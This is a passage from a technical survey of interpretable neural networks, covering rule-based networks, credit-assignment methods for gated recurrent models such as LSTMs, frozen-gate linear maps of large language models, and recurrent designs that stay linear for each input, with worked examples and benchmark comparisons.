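*Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, by Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, presents TT-rules, a method for turning an entire network into one fixed list of rules. The method first converts every feature into yes-or-no values, such as "more than 11 years of education". Small filters then each take at most nine of these values and output 0 or 1. A filter can contain several layers with ordinary weights, but nine binary inputs have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Running all of them through the filter gives a complete truth table, which a standard algorithm converts into the shortest equivalent logical formula.

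In one example, a filter with four inputs outputs 1 only if the first three are 0 and the last is 1. The filter slides along the list of features, as a convolution slides across an image, so the same formula produces a different rule at each position:

| Inputs | Rule |
|---|---|
| Male, university, married, born in US | Born in US, and not male, university-educated or married |
| University, married, born in US, born in UK | Born in UK, and not university-educated, married or born in US |

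Nobody is born in both countries, so the second rule doesn't need to exclude people born in the US. TT-rules can remove such conditions by marking impossible rows of the truth table as "don't care". It also merges filters whose outputs almost always agree or almost always disagree, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

The final layer adds up the weights of the rules that are true. These weights are the same for every input, unlike the coefficients in most of the designs so far.

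| Data set and measure | TT-rules | XGBoost | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.394 | 0.532 | 0.492 |
| COMPAS (AUC) | 0.742 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Census income (AUC) | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| FICO credit (AUC) | 0.800 | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| Diabetes patients (accuracy) | 58.4% | 59.1% | 60.3% |

The large lead on house prices is doubtful. A single decision tree had an error of 0.514, lower than XGBoost's, which suggests that XGBoost was poorly tuned. The three methods performed similarly on the other data sets.

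These results come from a large version of TT-rules with unrestricted weights. Benamira and colleagues also built a small version with simpler weights, many of them zero, and compared both with GL, a rule-based linear model that isn't a neural network. They measure complexity as the total size of all the rules. The last column shows the average rule size, which is this total divided by the number of rules.

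| Data set and model | Accuracy | Rules | Total size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, GL | 68.5% | 16 | 20 | 1.3 |
| COMPAS, small TT-rules | 66.4% | 13 | 155 | 12 |
| COMPAS, large TT-rules | 68.7% | 42 | 4,893 | 117 |
| Census, GL | 85.2% | 16 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Census, small TT-rules | 84.2% | 130 | 673 | 5 |
| Census, large TT-rules | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 | 80 |
| FICO, GL | 73.2% | 104 | 104 | 1 |
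| FICO, small TT-rules | 72.7% | 82 | 574 | 7 |
| FICO, large TT-rules | 73.3% | 807 | 103,763 | 129 |

GL was about as accurate as the large version and its rules were far simpler, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers the better trade-off. But they point out that GL can't handle more than two classes and failed on their two largest data sets, which measure the activity of more than 20,000 genes. TT-rules needed 1,064 rules for one of these and 9,472 for the other, where it reached 83.48% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for a plain linear model.

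### Neural Reasoning Networks

Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, build a network from "and" and "or" units that work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. An "and" unit starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted penalty for each input that falls short of 1. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and inputs of 0.9 and 0.6, the result is

1 − 1 × (1 − 0.9) − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.7

An "or" unit adds its weighted inputs, which here gives 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Both kinds of unit replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1, so this "or" unit outputs 1. A negative weight means "not" and replaces an input t with 1 − t.

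The "and" calculation can also be written as 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5, a linear model with a constant term. The limits at 0 and 1 work like ReLU's switch, so for each input the whole network reduces to a linear model of its starting truth values.

Carrow and colleagues turn the network into text instead of reporting this linear model. Their algorithm starts at the output, works out how true each input to a unit had to be to produce the unit's result, and keeps the inputs that were true enough. It then drops the "or" branches that don't hold for the example and combines overlapping conditions, so that "x > 3 and x > 5" becomes "x > 5". For a Californian district with house prices above the median, the explanation has eight conditions, including an average of more than 6.986 rooms and a population of at most 656. The list doesn't show each condition's weight.

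Gradient descent trains the weights, while a separate procedure replaces conditions with low weights whenever progress stalls. The networks have only about 1,000 parameters on average. The table shows how they did on 22 classification data sets:

| Rival | Neural Reasoning Network better | Rival better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Gradient boosted trees | 7 | 9 | 6 |
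| XGBoost | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Random forest | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Neural additive model | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Carrow and colleagues describe the performance as statistically similar to that of all these rivals except the ordinary network. But their test compares the two sets of scores without matching them by data set, so it can miss a small but consistent difference. The neural additive model, which uses a separate small network for each feature and adds their outputs, was better on 20 of the 22 data sets.

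The explanations averaged 14.8 conditions, compared with 21.3 features for methods that score every feature. To test faithfulness, Carrow and colleagues altered one feature at a time and checked whether features with higher importance scores had more effect on the AUC. The rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the neural additive model and 0.79 for SHAP applied to a random forest. SHAP did better on a second measure of correlation, with 0.91 against 0.83.

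### What rules add and what they hide

Rules can express effects that a linear model of the raw features misses. In the earlier model of flat prices, a new flat has an age of zero, so its age contributes nothing. A rule such as "if the flat is less than five years old, add 15" would raise the predicted price because the flat is new. A rule can also combine features, for example by adding 15 only if the flat is both new and large.

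However, the first rule gives no information about the effect of one more year, except at the five-year threshold, where the price drops by 15. The combined rule makes a single contribution of 15, which the linear model does not divide between age and size. This matters little for a rule with two conditions, but the average rule in the large TT-rules model of the census data has a size of 80.

A short list of rules can show how a model behaves for everyone, but a list of 9,472 rules is too long to check by hand. Benamira and colleagues drew the four rules of a small census model as diagrams. One rule lowers the score of anyone born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, so a reader can see that the model would probably fail in South America. They then raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6% by editing the rules by hand and adding a fifth.

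The rules in a long list also interact. Suppose one rule adds 3 points for being married and another subtracts 2 for being married and under 30. Marriage then raises a 25-year-old's score by only 1 point, but a reader can't see this from either rule alone. If each of the 288 census rules used five of the 100 yes-or-no features, the average feature would appear in about 14 rules, and a reader would have to combine them all to find its effect.

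Listing only the conditions behind one prediction, as Neural Reasoning Networks do, avoids this work but doesn't show how the whole model behaves. Carrow and colleagues didn't test their explanations on users, so it's also unclear how well people understand lists of about 15 conditions.

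## Why gates in recurrent networks obstruct the reduction

Most of the networks described so far receive their whole input at once. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. After each step it keeps a list of numbers, called its state, which it combines with the new element at the next step. It uses the same weights at every step.

### Unrolling a plain recurrent network

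The simplest example has one number per step and one unit in its state:

hₜ = ReLU(0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The state starts at zero, and the output is the state after the third step. Unrolling the network means writing out its steps in order:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(0.5h₁ + x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(0.5h₂ + x₃)

This is an ordinary three-layer ReLU network in which each layer receives one new input. For the sequence (4, −1, 2), the states are 4, 1 and 2.5. The unit is on at every step, so the output is 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃, with contributions of 1, −0.5 and 2. For (4, −3, 2), the unit is off at the second step, which sets the state to 0. The output is then x₃ = 2, and the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are zero.

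With more units, let U hold the weights for the input and V the weights for the previous state. The coefficients of the three elements in the last state are then

D₃VD₂VD₁U, D₃VD₂U and D₃U

where the D matrices record which units are on, as in any unwrapped ReLU network. Villani and McBurney reach the same conclusion by treating recurrent networks as a special case of graph networks. Recurrence therefore doesn't prevent the reduction, although the activation pattern gets long. A state of 100 units has 2,000 switches after 20 words.

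The problem with this network is its short memory. Each further step halves the coefficient of x₁, so after ten more steps it is about 0.0002. In *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) traces a related problem in training to the gradient, which contains a product with one matrix per step. This product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Researchers introduced gates largely to solve these problems, but gates make the linear model hard to define.

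### The LSTM

The best-known gated design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In its now standard form, it has a second list of numbers, the cell c, and computes three gates and a candidate at each step:

iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Vᵢhₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

oₜ = σ(Wₒxₜ + Vₒhₜ₋₁ + bₒ)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

It then updates the cell and the state, multiplying entry by entry:

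cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid σ keeps the gates between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell remains, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell reaches the state. If f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell can hold a value almost unchanged for many steps.

The first obstacle is that sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, so there are no activation patterns and no regions where all inputs share a linear model. For a single input, we can still get a linear form by writing tanh(z) as z times tanh(z)/z, just as *B-cos LM* treats GELU. The sigmoid also needs a constant term, because it equals 0.5 at zero and no coefficient can turn zero into 0.5.

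The second obstacle is the multiplication. In fₜ × cₜ₋₁, both factors depend on the input, and so do both factors in iₜ × gₜ. This problem remains even if every curve is replaced with straight pieces. Suppose a gate equals 0.25x₂ + 0.5 between its limits of 0 and 1, and it multiplies the signal x₁. The result is

(0.25x₂ + 0.5)x₁ = 0.25x₁x₂ + 0.5x₁

Gates obstruct the reduction because they multiply values that each depend on the input. Even when a gate and a candidate are both linear in the input, their product is quadratic. In an LSTM whose gates and other activations are all piecewise linear, the first state is the product of an output gate, an input gate and a candidate, so it is cubic. At the next step, each of these factors depends on the previous state, which raises the degree to as much as 9 after two steps and 27 after three. Within a region where every activation stays on one linear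 piece, the network is therefore a polynomial instead of a linear model.

Villani and McBurney state a result for such products. They consider two ReLU layers whose outputs are multiplied entry by entry, and conclude that the decomposition leads to "higher order forms, instead of linear models". Their printed formula omits one of the weight matrices and keeps the biases of units that are off. With both errors corrected, it reads

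D₁Wa × D₂Vz + D₁b × D₂Vz + D₁Wa × D₂c + D₁b × D₂c

Here a and z are the inputs to the two layers, W and V their weights, and b and c their biases. For example, ReLU(x₁ + 1) × ReLU(x₂ + 2) equals x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2 when both units are on. When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the terms are 6, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 15. The 4 depends only on x₁ and the 3 only on x₂, but the 6 depends on both.

Villani and McBurney mention LSTMs as their motivation, but their result covers only ReLU factors, not the sigmoid and tanh of a standard LSTM. It also doesn't rule out an exact linear model for a single input. At (2, 3), for example, the term x₁x₂ equals both 3x₁ and 2x₂, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either.

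### Freezing the gate

The usual remedy is to compute the gate and then treat its value as a fixed number. Take

y = σ(x₂) × x₁

At (2, 3) the gate is σ(3) = 0.953 and the output is 1.905. With the gate frozen, the linear model is 0.953x₁. It has no constant term and reproduces the output exactly, but x₁ contributes all of the 1.905 and x₂ contributes nothing. Changing x₂ to −3 would lower the gate to 0.047 and make the output 20 times smaller, at 0.095, but the contribution of x₂ would still be zero.

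Shapley values split the credit differently. If zero replaces any missing feature, the output is 1 for x₁ alone, since σ(0) = 0.5, and 0 for x₂ alone. Adding x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is missing and by 1.905 if it is present, an average of about 1.45. Adding x₂ raises it by 0 or 0.905, an average of about 0.45. These values depend on the baseline. If −3 replaces a missing x₂ instead, the values become 1 for x₁ and 0.905 for x₂.

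Freezing also changes the apparent effect of earlier states. Livi studies a simpler gated network, which mixes its old state s with a candidate φ:

new state = g × φ + (1 − g) × s

The exact derivative of the new state with respect to the old state s has three terms: one for the path through the candidate φ, one for the part of the state that is carried over, and (φ − s) times the derivative of the gate. Freezing the gate removes the third term. Suppose the old state is 1, the input is 2, the candidate is their sum and the gate is σ(2s − 2) = 0.5, so the new state is 2. With the gate frozen, the derivative is 1. The true derivative is 2, because raising the old state also opens the gate further and lets in more of the larger candidate. Livi derived these formulas to study training, where the third term affects how the weights change.

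### Relevance propagation

Several methods for explaining LSTMs amount to different rules for dividing credit for a product among its factors. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTMs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. This post-hoc method passes a class score back through the network. At a weighted sum, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term. If a unit computes 6 − 1 = 5 and has a relevance of 10, the first input gets 12 and the second −2. A bias also takes a share, which no feature receives by default.

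When a gate multiplies a signal, Arras and colleagues assign all the relevance of the product to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how large the product was and therefore how much relevance the product received from later layers. Giving the gate no relevance is the same choice as freezing it. Apart from a small number added to prevent division by zero, the method returns the contributions of the linear model with frozen gates and with tanh(z)/z as the coefficient for each tanh.

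In the example, x₂ feeds only the gate, but each word in an LSTM feeds both the gates and the candidate, so a word that acts partly through gates can still receive relevance. The "n't" in a film review counted as evidence for the class "very negative" when "worth" followed and against it when "waste" followed.

Arras and colleagues tested relevance propagation on an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences. On correctly classified sentences, deleting the words with the highest relevance reduced accuracy faster than deleting those with the largest squared gradients. On misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should remove the evidence against the true class. Relevance propagation again did best, and squared gradients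 did worse than random deletion. A squared gradient can't be negative, so its lowest scores go to unimportant words instead of misleading ones.

### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduces contextual decomposition, a method meant to keep the interactions that a single score per word leaves out. Given a phrase, it splits every LSTM state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves anything else. The two parts always add up to the actual state.

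To split a product, the method first splits each factor into a sum. For tanh(y₁ + y₂), the share of y₁ is its average effect over the two possible orders of adding the terms:

½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

With y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −1, the shares are 1.244 and −0.482, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.762. Multiplying out the two sums produces cross-terms. Terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, count towards the phrase. All other terms, including products of the phrase with other words, go to the remainder. Murdoch and colleagues split the input and forget gates this way but leave the output gate whole, and therefore frozen, because splitting it didn't improve their results.

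For σ(x₂) × x₁ at (2, 3), the method splits the gate into its resting value of 0.5 and 0.453 from x₂. The score of x₁ alone is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the score of x₂ alone is 0, and the two together score 1.905. The difference of 0.905 is their interaction. The table compares the ways of dividing the same output, including two other rules for relevance propagation:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
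| Frozen gate, or all relevance to the signal | 1.905 | 0 | – |
| Half to each factor | 0.953 | 0.953 | – |
| In proportion to the factors' values | 1.291 | 0.615 | – |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 1.453 | 0.453 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 1 | 0 | 0.905 |

Every row adds up to the output, so completeness isn't enough to determine which rule is right. Input × gradient gives 1.905 and 0.271, which add up to 2.176, more than the output.

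Murdoch and colleagues compared the word scores from their LSTMs with the coefficients of a logistic regression. The correlation was 0.76 for film reviews, versus 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for three other methods. For Yelp reviews of businesses it was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of the best alternative method.

Contextual decomposition stood out more from the other methods on phrases. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also collected film reviews in which one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how well each method separated positive from negative passages. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient method 0.61 and integrated gradients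 0.33. The interaction scores also distinguished phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting".

These results show that the scores agree with human labels, which is evidence of plausibility. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an LSTM may process "favorite" differently after "used to be". *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) builds on contextual decomposition but calls it "only an approximation" of a word's impact. It says that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is another source of error.

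### Comparing the rules

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object to using logistic regression as a standard because it ignores word order and context. They instead trained LSTMs on arithmetic with a known answer. Each sequence contained two marked numbers among irrelevant ones, and the network had to add the marked numbers or subtract the second from the first. A good explanation should assign all the relevance to those two numbers. For each task, they trained 50 networks with one hidden unit each.

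They also removed up to three words from film reviews, starting with the most relevant. The last column of the table gives the resulting loss of accuracy, on a scale set to 0 for removing words at random and 100 for a method that measures how deleting each word affects the class probability.

| Method | Relevance on the right numbers, addition | Relevance on the right numbers, subtraction | Word removal |
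|---|---|---|---|
| All relevance to the signal | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| In proportion to the factors' values | 18% | 15% | 15 |
| Half to each factor | 54% | 42% | −3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100% | 49% | 92 |
| Input × gradient | 100% | 98% | 66 |
| Setting each input to zero | 100% | 25% | 96 |

Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the network uses its gates to track which came first. Contextual decomposition failed on subtraction, possibly because the gates were close to 0 or 1, where splitting them into a sum is inaccurate. Setting an input to zero probably failed because the networks had never been trained on a sequence with only one marked number.

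Passing all the relevance to the signal was the only rule that did well on all three tests, and Arras and colleagues recommend it. They had proposed the rule themselves, but it beat the other two relevance propagation rules by too wide a margin to dismiss. Still, the arithmetic tasks favor this rule because the correct answer is a linear function of the two marked numbers, so any relevance that reaches the other inputs through a gate counts as an error. The tasks don't cover cases like σ(x₂) × x₁, where the gate's input x₂ is part of the answer. Arras and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient.

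The film reviews are closer to that case. In 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. The rule therefore assigned positive relevance to the negation, even though it assigns none to gates. The rule is a reasonable default for LSTMs, but a word's score can still omit much of the word's effect through the gates. Some recurrent designs avoid this problem by restricting how the state can interact with the gates.

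### Attention and gated activations

Transformers have no recurrent state, but their attention layers also multiply two signals, since the weights and the values both depend on the tokens. If two tokens have scores of x₂ and 0 and values of x₁ and 0, the softmax gives the first token a weight of σ(x₂), and the output is σ(x₂) × x₁. The example above is therefore a small attention layer, and freezing its weights, as the B-cos transformers do, again gives x₂ no credit.

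Many language models also use gated activations. SwiGLU, the version in Llama 3, computes

Swish(Wx) × Zx

where W and Z are weight matrices and Swish(z) = z × σ(z). In an LSTM, the gate is easy to identify because it lies between 0 and 1. Here both factors can have any size, so it is less clear which one to freeze. Suppose the first factor receives only x₁ = 3 and the second only x₂ = 2. The output is Swish(3) × 2 = 5.72. Freezing Swish(x₁) assigns all of it to x₂. Freezing σ(x₁) and x₂ assigns all of it to x₁. The two linear models are equally exact and give opposite explanations.

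### Exact linear maps of language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies frozen gates to whole language models. The idea of freezing the nonlinear parts comes from Elhage and colleagues' work on small attention-only transformers, and a similar method had already worked for image-denoising networks. Golden uses open-weight models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. Many such models have no biases in their linear layers, so freezing leaves no constant term.

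Golden freezes three parts of the model:

| Part of the model | Frozen | Still linear |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The division by the size of the signal | The signal |
| Gated activation | The Swish factor, or its GELU equivalent | The other factor |
| Attention | The softmax weights | The values |

Freezing doesn't change the prediction, because it affects only the calculation of the derivatives. The result is one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) by its matrix and adding the results gives the output embedding, which the model uses to predict the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 entries, so each matrix has about 9.4 million coefficients.

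For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the typical reconstruction error was about a millionth of the spread of the output values in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. The error comes from rounding, since the method is mathematically exact. With nothing frozen, the ordinary derivatives didn't reproduce the output. The low error confirms that the sum is complete, but it would be just as low if Golden had frozen the other factor in SwiGLU.

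Nobody can read millions of coefficients, so Golden used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions ranked by strength. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix. Golden then looked up the tokens whose embeddings were closest to the strongest directions. For the bridge text, Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and the strongest output directions matched tokens such as "most" and "one". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", as well as some tokens with no clear connection to the text.

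The same analysis works for each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers produced no intelligible words. Terms for bridges appeared in the middle layers, followed by places around San Francisco and finally the predicted word, "Golden". Golden also took the matrices that a middle layer applies to "The Golden Gate" and added their effect to the processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Gemma 3 12B, given a text about New York, generated text about a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". These are pilot results, and the detailed word lists come from a single sentence, so it isn't clear how often the directions are this easy to interpret.

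Each map is also valid for only one text. Unlike a ReLU network, the model has no linear regions, and Golden found that these matrices change sharply even a short distance from the original embeddings. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens with nothing in between. But a reader still has to run the model again to find out what would happen if "Marin" were "Oakland", because the new word would change the attention weights and gated activations, which are fixed in the first map.

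## Recurrent networks designed to stay linear for each input

Golden had to freeze three parts of a network that was not designed to be linear. Some recurrent networks need less freezing because their designers removed the nonlinear steps or limited them to a few units.

### A matrix for every symbol

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the activation function altogether. Their network, the ISAN, reads text one symbol at a time, and every symbol in its alphabet has its own learned matrix and bias. If Mₜ and vₜ are the matrix and bias of the symbol at step t, the state is

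hₜ = Mₜhₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The scores for the next symbol are Rhₜ + r, where the matrix R and the constants r are the same at every step. Writing out three steps gives

h₃ = M₃M₂M₁h₀ + M₃M₂v₁ + M₃v₂ + v₃

Each bias enters the state once and then passes through the matrices of all later symbols. The contribution of the symbol at step s to the scores at step t is therefore

R Mₜ Mₜ₋₁ … Mₛ₊₁ vₛ

These contributions add up to the scores, apart from r and the term with the starting state h₀, which belong to no symbol.

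For example, the alphabet might have two symbols and the state might be two numbers that start at (0, 0). The output is twice the first number plus the second.

| Symbol | Effect of its matrix | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | Halves the first number | (1, 0) |
| B | Swaps the two numbers | (0, 2) |

For the sequence ABA, the states are (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3), so the output is 5. The first A adds (1, 0) to the state. The matrix of B turns this into (0, 1), and the matrix of the last A leaves it unchanged, so the first A contributes 1 to the output. B and the last A each contribute 2.

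If we replace B with another A, the output falls by 1.5, to 3.5. The middle symbol's contribution falls by only 1, from 2 to 1. The first A's contribution falls by the other 0.5, because B's matrix had moved that A's signal to a place where the last A couldn't halve it. The matrices therefore act as frozen gates. A symbol's contribution includes the effect of its bias but not what its matrix does to the signals from earlier symbols. A symbol with a bias of zero would contribute nothing, even if its matrix erased the whole state.

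Foerster and colleagues tested the ISAN on Text8, Wikipedia text that uses only 27 characters (the letters and the space). The table gives the loss in bits per character, where lower is better. The GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM. The scores for the models compared with the ISAN come from an earlier paper.

| Maximum parameters | ISAN | Plain recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
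| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 1.68 |
| 1,280,000 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The ISAN was the worst of the four at the smallest size and matched the others at the largest. Using a different matrix for each character accounts for most of its performance, since a linear recurrent network with one matrix for all characters had a loss of 3.1 at every size. The ISAN did worse than an LSTM on the Billion Word Benchmark, a larger and more varied collection. It reached 1.36 bits with 41 million parameters, while the LSTM reached 1.1 with 44 million.

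The contributions can explain single predictions. After "annual reve", the network predicts "n", as in "revenue". Without the contributions from the letters of "annual", it would predict "r", as in "reverse". Because the contributions add up, Foerster and colleagues also summed them over whole words and found that "was" and "higher" contributed strongly to predicting the letters of "than".

Another of their experiments shows how misleading the contributions can be. They kept only the contributions of spaces and set all others to zero. Beyond the third letter of a word, the network still predicted the next character with a median loss below 1 bit. The contribution of a space contains information about the letters that follow it because it has passed through the matrices of those letters. The explanation assigns all of this information to the space, even though the space itself holds none of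 it.

Because an ISAN has no activation function, an analyst can also describe its state in new coordinates that mix the original units, without changing the network's outputs. ReLU prevents this because it switches each unit on or off separately. Foerster and colleagues used such a change of coordinates to work out completely how an ISAN with 35 units counted brackets. The network had to track the nesting depth of round and square brackets, from 0 to 5, and report both depths one step late. In suitable coordinates, its state contained one marker for each current depth and one for each reported depth. The matrix for "[" moved the square-bracket marker up by one place, left the round-bracket marker where it was, and copied the old depths to the output. The network used only 24 of its 35 dimensions. This analysis explains the network's behavior on every possible sequence, which no list of contributions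 does, but the task is far simpler than predicting text.

The design needs a separate matrix for every symbol. The Text8 network has 216 units, so each matrix has 46,656 entries and the 27 matrices have about 1.3 million in total. A network of the same size with a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 2.3 billion. When Foerster and colleagues used all 729 pairs of characters as symbols, the LSTM did better with the same number of parameters, at 3.4 bits per pair against 3.55. The design also can't store a matrix for every value of a continuous input, such as temperature. Foerster and colleagues suggest generating the matrices with another network, but that network could then make a decision itself and encode it in the coefficients, where it would be hard to detect.

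### Almost-linear recurrent networks

A network can accept continuous inputs if its own state selects the matrix. Plain ReLU recurrent networks work this way, but with 100 units they have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off at each step. An almost-linear recurrent network applies ReLU to only P of its units and leaves the rest linear:

zₜ = Azₜ₋₁ + Vφ(zₜ₋₁) + Usₜ + b

Here z is the state, s is the input, and φ is the step that applies ReLU to the P chosen units. There are at most 2^P linear regimes, so three ReLU units give at most eight. In each regime, the network multiplies the previous state by the fixed matrix A + VD, where D records which units are on. An input's contribution is again a product of matrices, with one factor for each later step. With one ReLU unit, a hundred steps can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ different products, but they all combine the same two matrices, which an analyst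 can study. The network adds the bias b at every step, so the constant term can grow large.

In *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) varied P to find out how much nonlinearity different memory tasks need.

| Task | No ReLU units | Some ReLU units | Only ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | About the same | About the same | About the same |
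| Handwritten digits, read as a sequence of pixels | Good | Up to 98.6% | Lower |
| Repeating 8 symbols after 200 empty steps | Above chance | Often perfect with one | Worst |
| Adding two marked numbers in a long sequence | Fails | Error far lower with one | Error rises again |
| Judging a sum by a rule given at the start | 50% | Up to 96% with one | – |
| Turning commands into actions (SCAN) | 20–30% | Over 99.9% with 32 of 128 | About 96% |

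For film reviews, the network added up evidence along a single direction, which accounted for 98% of the variation in its state. Words such as "worst" and "terrible" caused almost all the large changes. A linear recurrence can do this, and its contributions describe the computation well.

To add only the marked numbers, the network needs a gate that blocks the unmarked ones. A single ReLU unit can do this. If x is a number between 0 and 1 and m is a mark that is 1 or 0, then ReLU(x + m − 1) equals x when the mark is 1 and zero otherwise. At x = 0.7 and m = 1, the linear model has contributions of 0.7 from the number and 1 from the mark, and a constant term of −1. The constant cancels the mark's contribution, but the mark still appears in the explanation, which it would not if the network multiplied x by m and the linear model treated m as a fixed coefficient. When the mark is 0, the unit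 is off and both inputs have coefficients of zero, so the explanation doesn't show that the missing mark suppressed the number.

In the task with a rule, the network saw a cue and then 100 numbers, and had to report either the sign of their sum or the opposite sign, depending on the cue. One linear unit and one ReLU unit were enough. The cue put the ReLU unit into one of two regimes, and the linear unit added up the numbers in one regime and their negatives in the other. Someone reading the coefficients for one sequence would see their signs but not the cue that had set them.

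Brenner and Koppe also used recordings from the auditory cortex of rodents that switched between responding to a sound's pitch and to its location. Linear networks with three units often made every choice correctly. When the networks also had to reproduce the activity of the recorded neurons, linear ones reached only about 87% accuracy, and adding ReLU units helped. In the networks that scored above 99%, the trials under the two rules fell almost entirely into separate regimes.

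The SCAN task, which uses commands like "run opposite left after walk right", required one network to read the command and another to produce the actions. The pair could still reach 99% accuracy with a linear first network if the second had enough ReLU units. When the second network was linear, accuracy stayed below 80% regardless of the first network.

The 2025 version of the study concludes that minimal nonlinearity is often optimal. The published version, *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026), limits the claim mainly to small data sets and to tasks that require switching between linear regimes. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since most of the tasks are small and artificial. Some of the networks also processed their inputs with nonlinear layers first. For the digits, a convolution mixed neighbouring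 pixels before the recurrent network received them, so the recurrent network's contributions don't correspond to single pixels.

Training can fail to find a solution even when a network has enough ReLU units to represent it. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, derive the minimum number of ReLU units from the number of fixed points, which are states that the network maps to themselves. Each regime normally has at most one fixed point, because finding it means solving a linear equation. A system with five fixed points therefore needs at least five regimes, which takes three ReLU units because two give only four. Networks trained with only the minimum number of units often failed. Tamura and Tanaka therefore trained networks with more ReLU units, ten in one experiment, and looked for units they could make linear without merging two regimes that contained fixed points.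 They then retrained the network while gradually making those units linear. This method found minimal networks much more often, both on simulated chaotic systems and on tasks that required storing two or three bits. The result is still one recurrent network whose matrices follow from its own weights, unlike Aletheia's merged regions.

### NeuroView-RNN

Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, keep the recurrent network as it is, gates included, and change only the output layer. An ordinary classifier uses the last state. Theirs uses the states from all steps, after a ReLU, and gives each step its own weights:

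output = V₁ReLU(h₁) + V₂ReLU(h₂) + … + V_T ReLU(h_T)

The output is exactly linear in these values, so it splits into one contribution per step. Barberan and colleagues mostly interpret the weights themselves, which are the same for every input and show which steps can matter for a class.

This guarantee is weaker than the ISAN's because each state depends on all the inputs so far. Suppose an LSTM reads a 1 at the first step and zeros at the next two, and its cell holds the 1 throughout. If only the third step has a large output weight, that step makes the whole contribution, although its input was zero. The reader would have to explain the LSTM to find out that the first input mattered. The output of any network with a linear last layer can be split into contributions in the same way, and Lobet and Chiaromonte object to learned concepts for this reason.

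The extra weights usually improved accuracy. The best NeuroView network beat the best conventional recurrent network on 14 of 20 time-series data sets, tied on 3 and lost on 3. On Adiac, it reached 74.7% accuracy, against 49.6% for the conventional network. It did slightly worse on film reviews, with 90.1% against 91.9% for the best GRU. Each step has its own weights, so all sequences must have the same length, and Barberan and colleagues padded the reviews with zeros to 1,000 steps. With 128 units, that requires 128,000 output weights per class instead of 128.

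### State-space models with a fixed recurrence

State-space models go further in the other direction and make the recurrence itself linear:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

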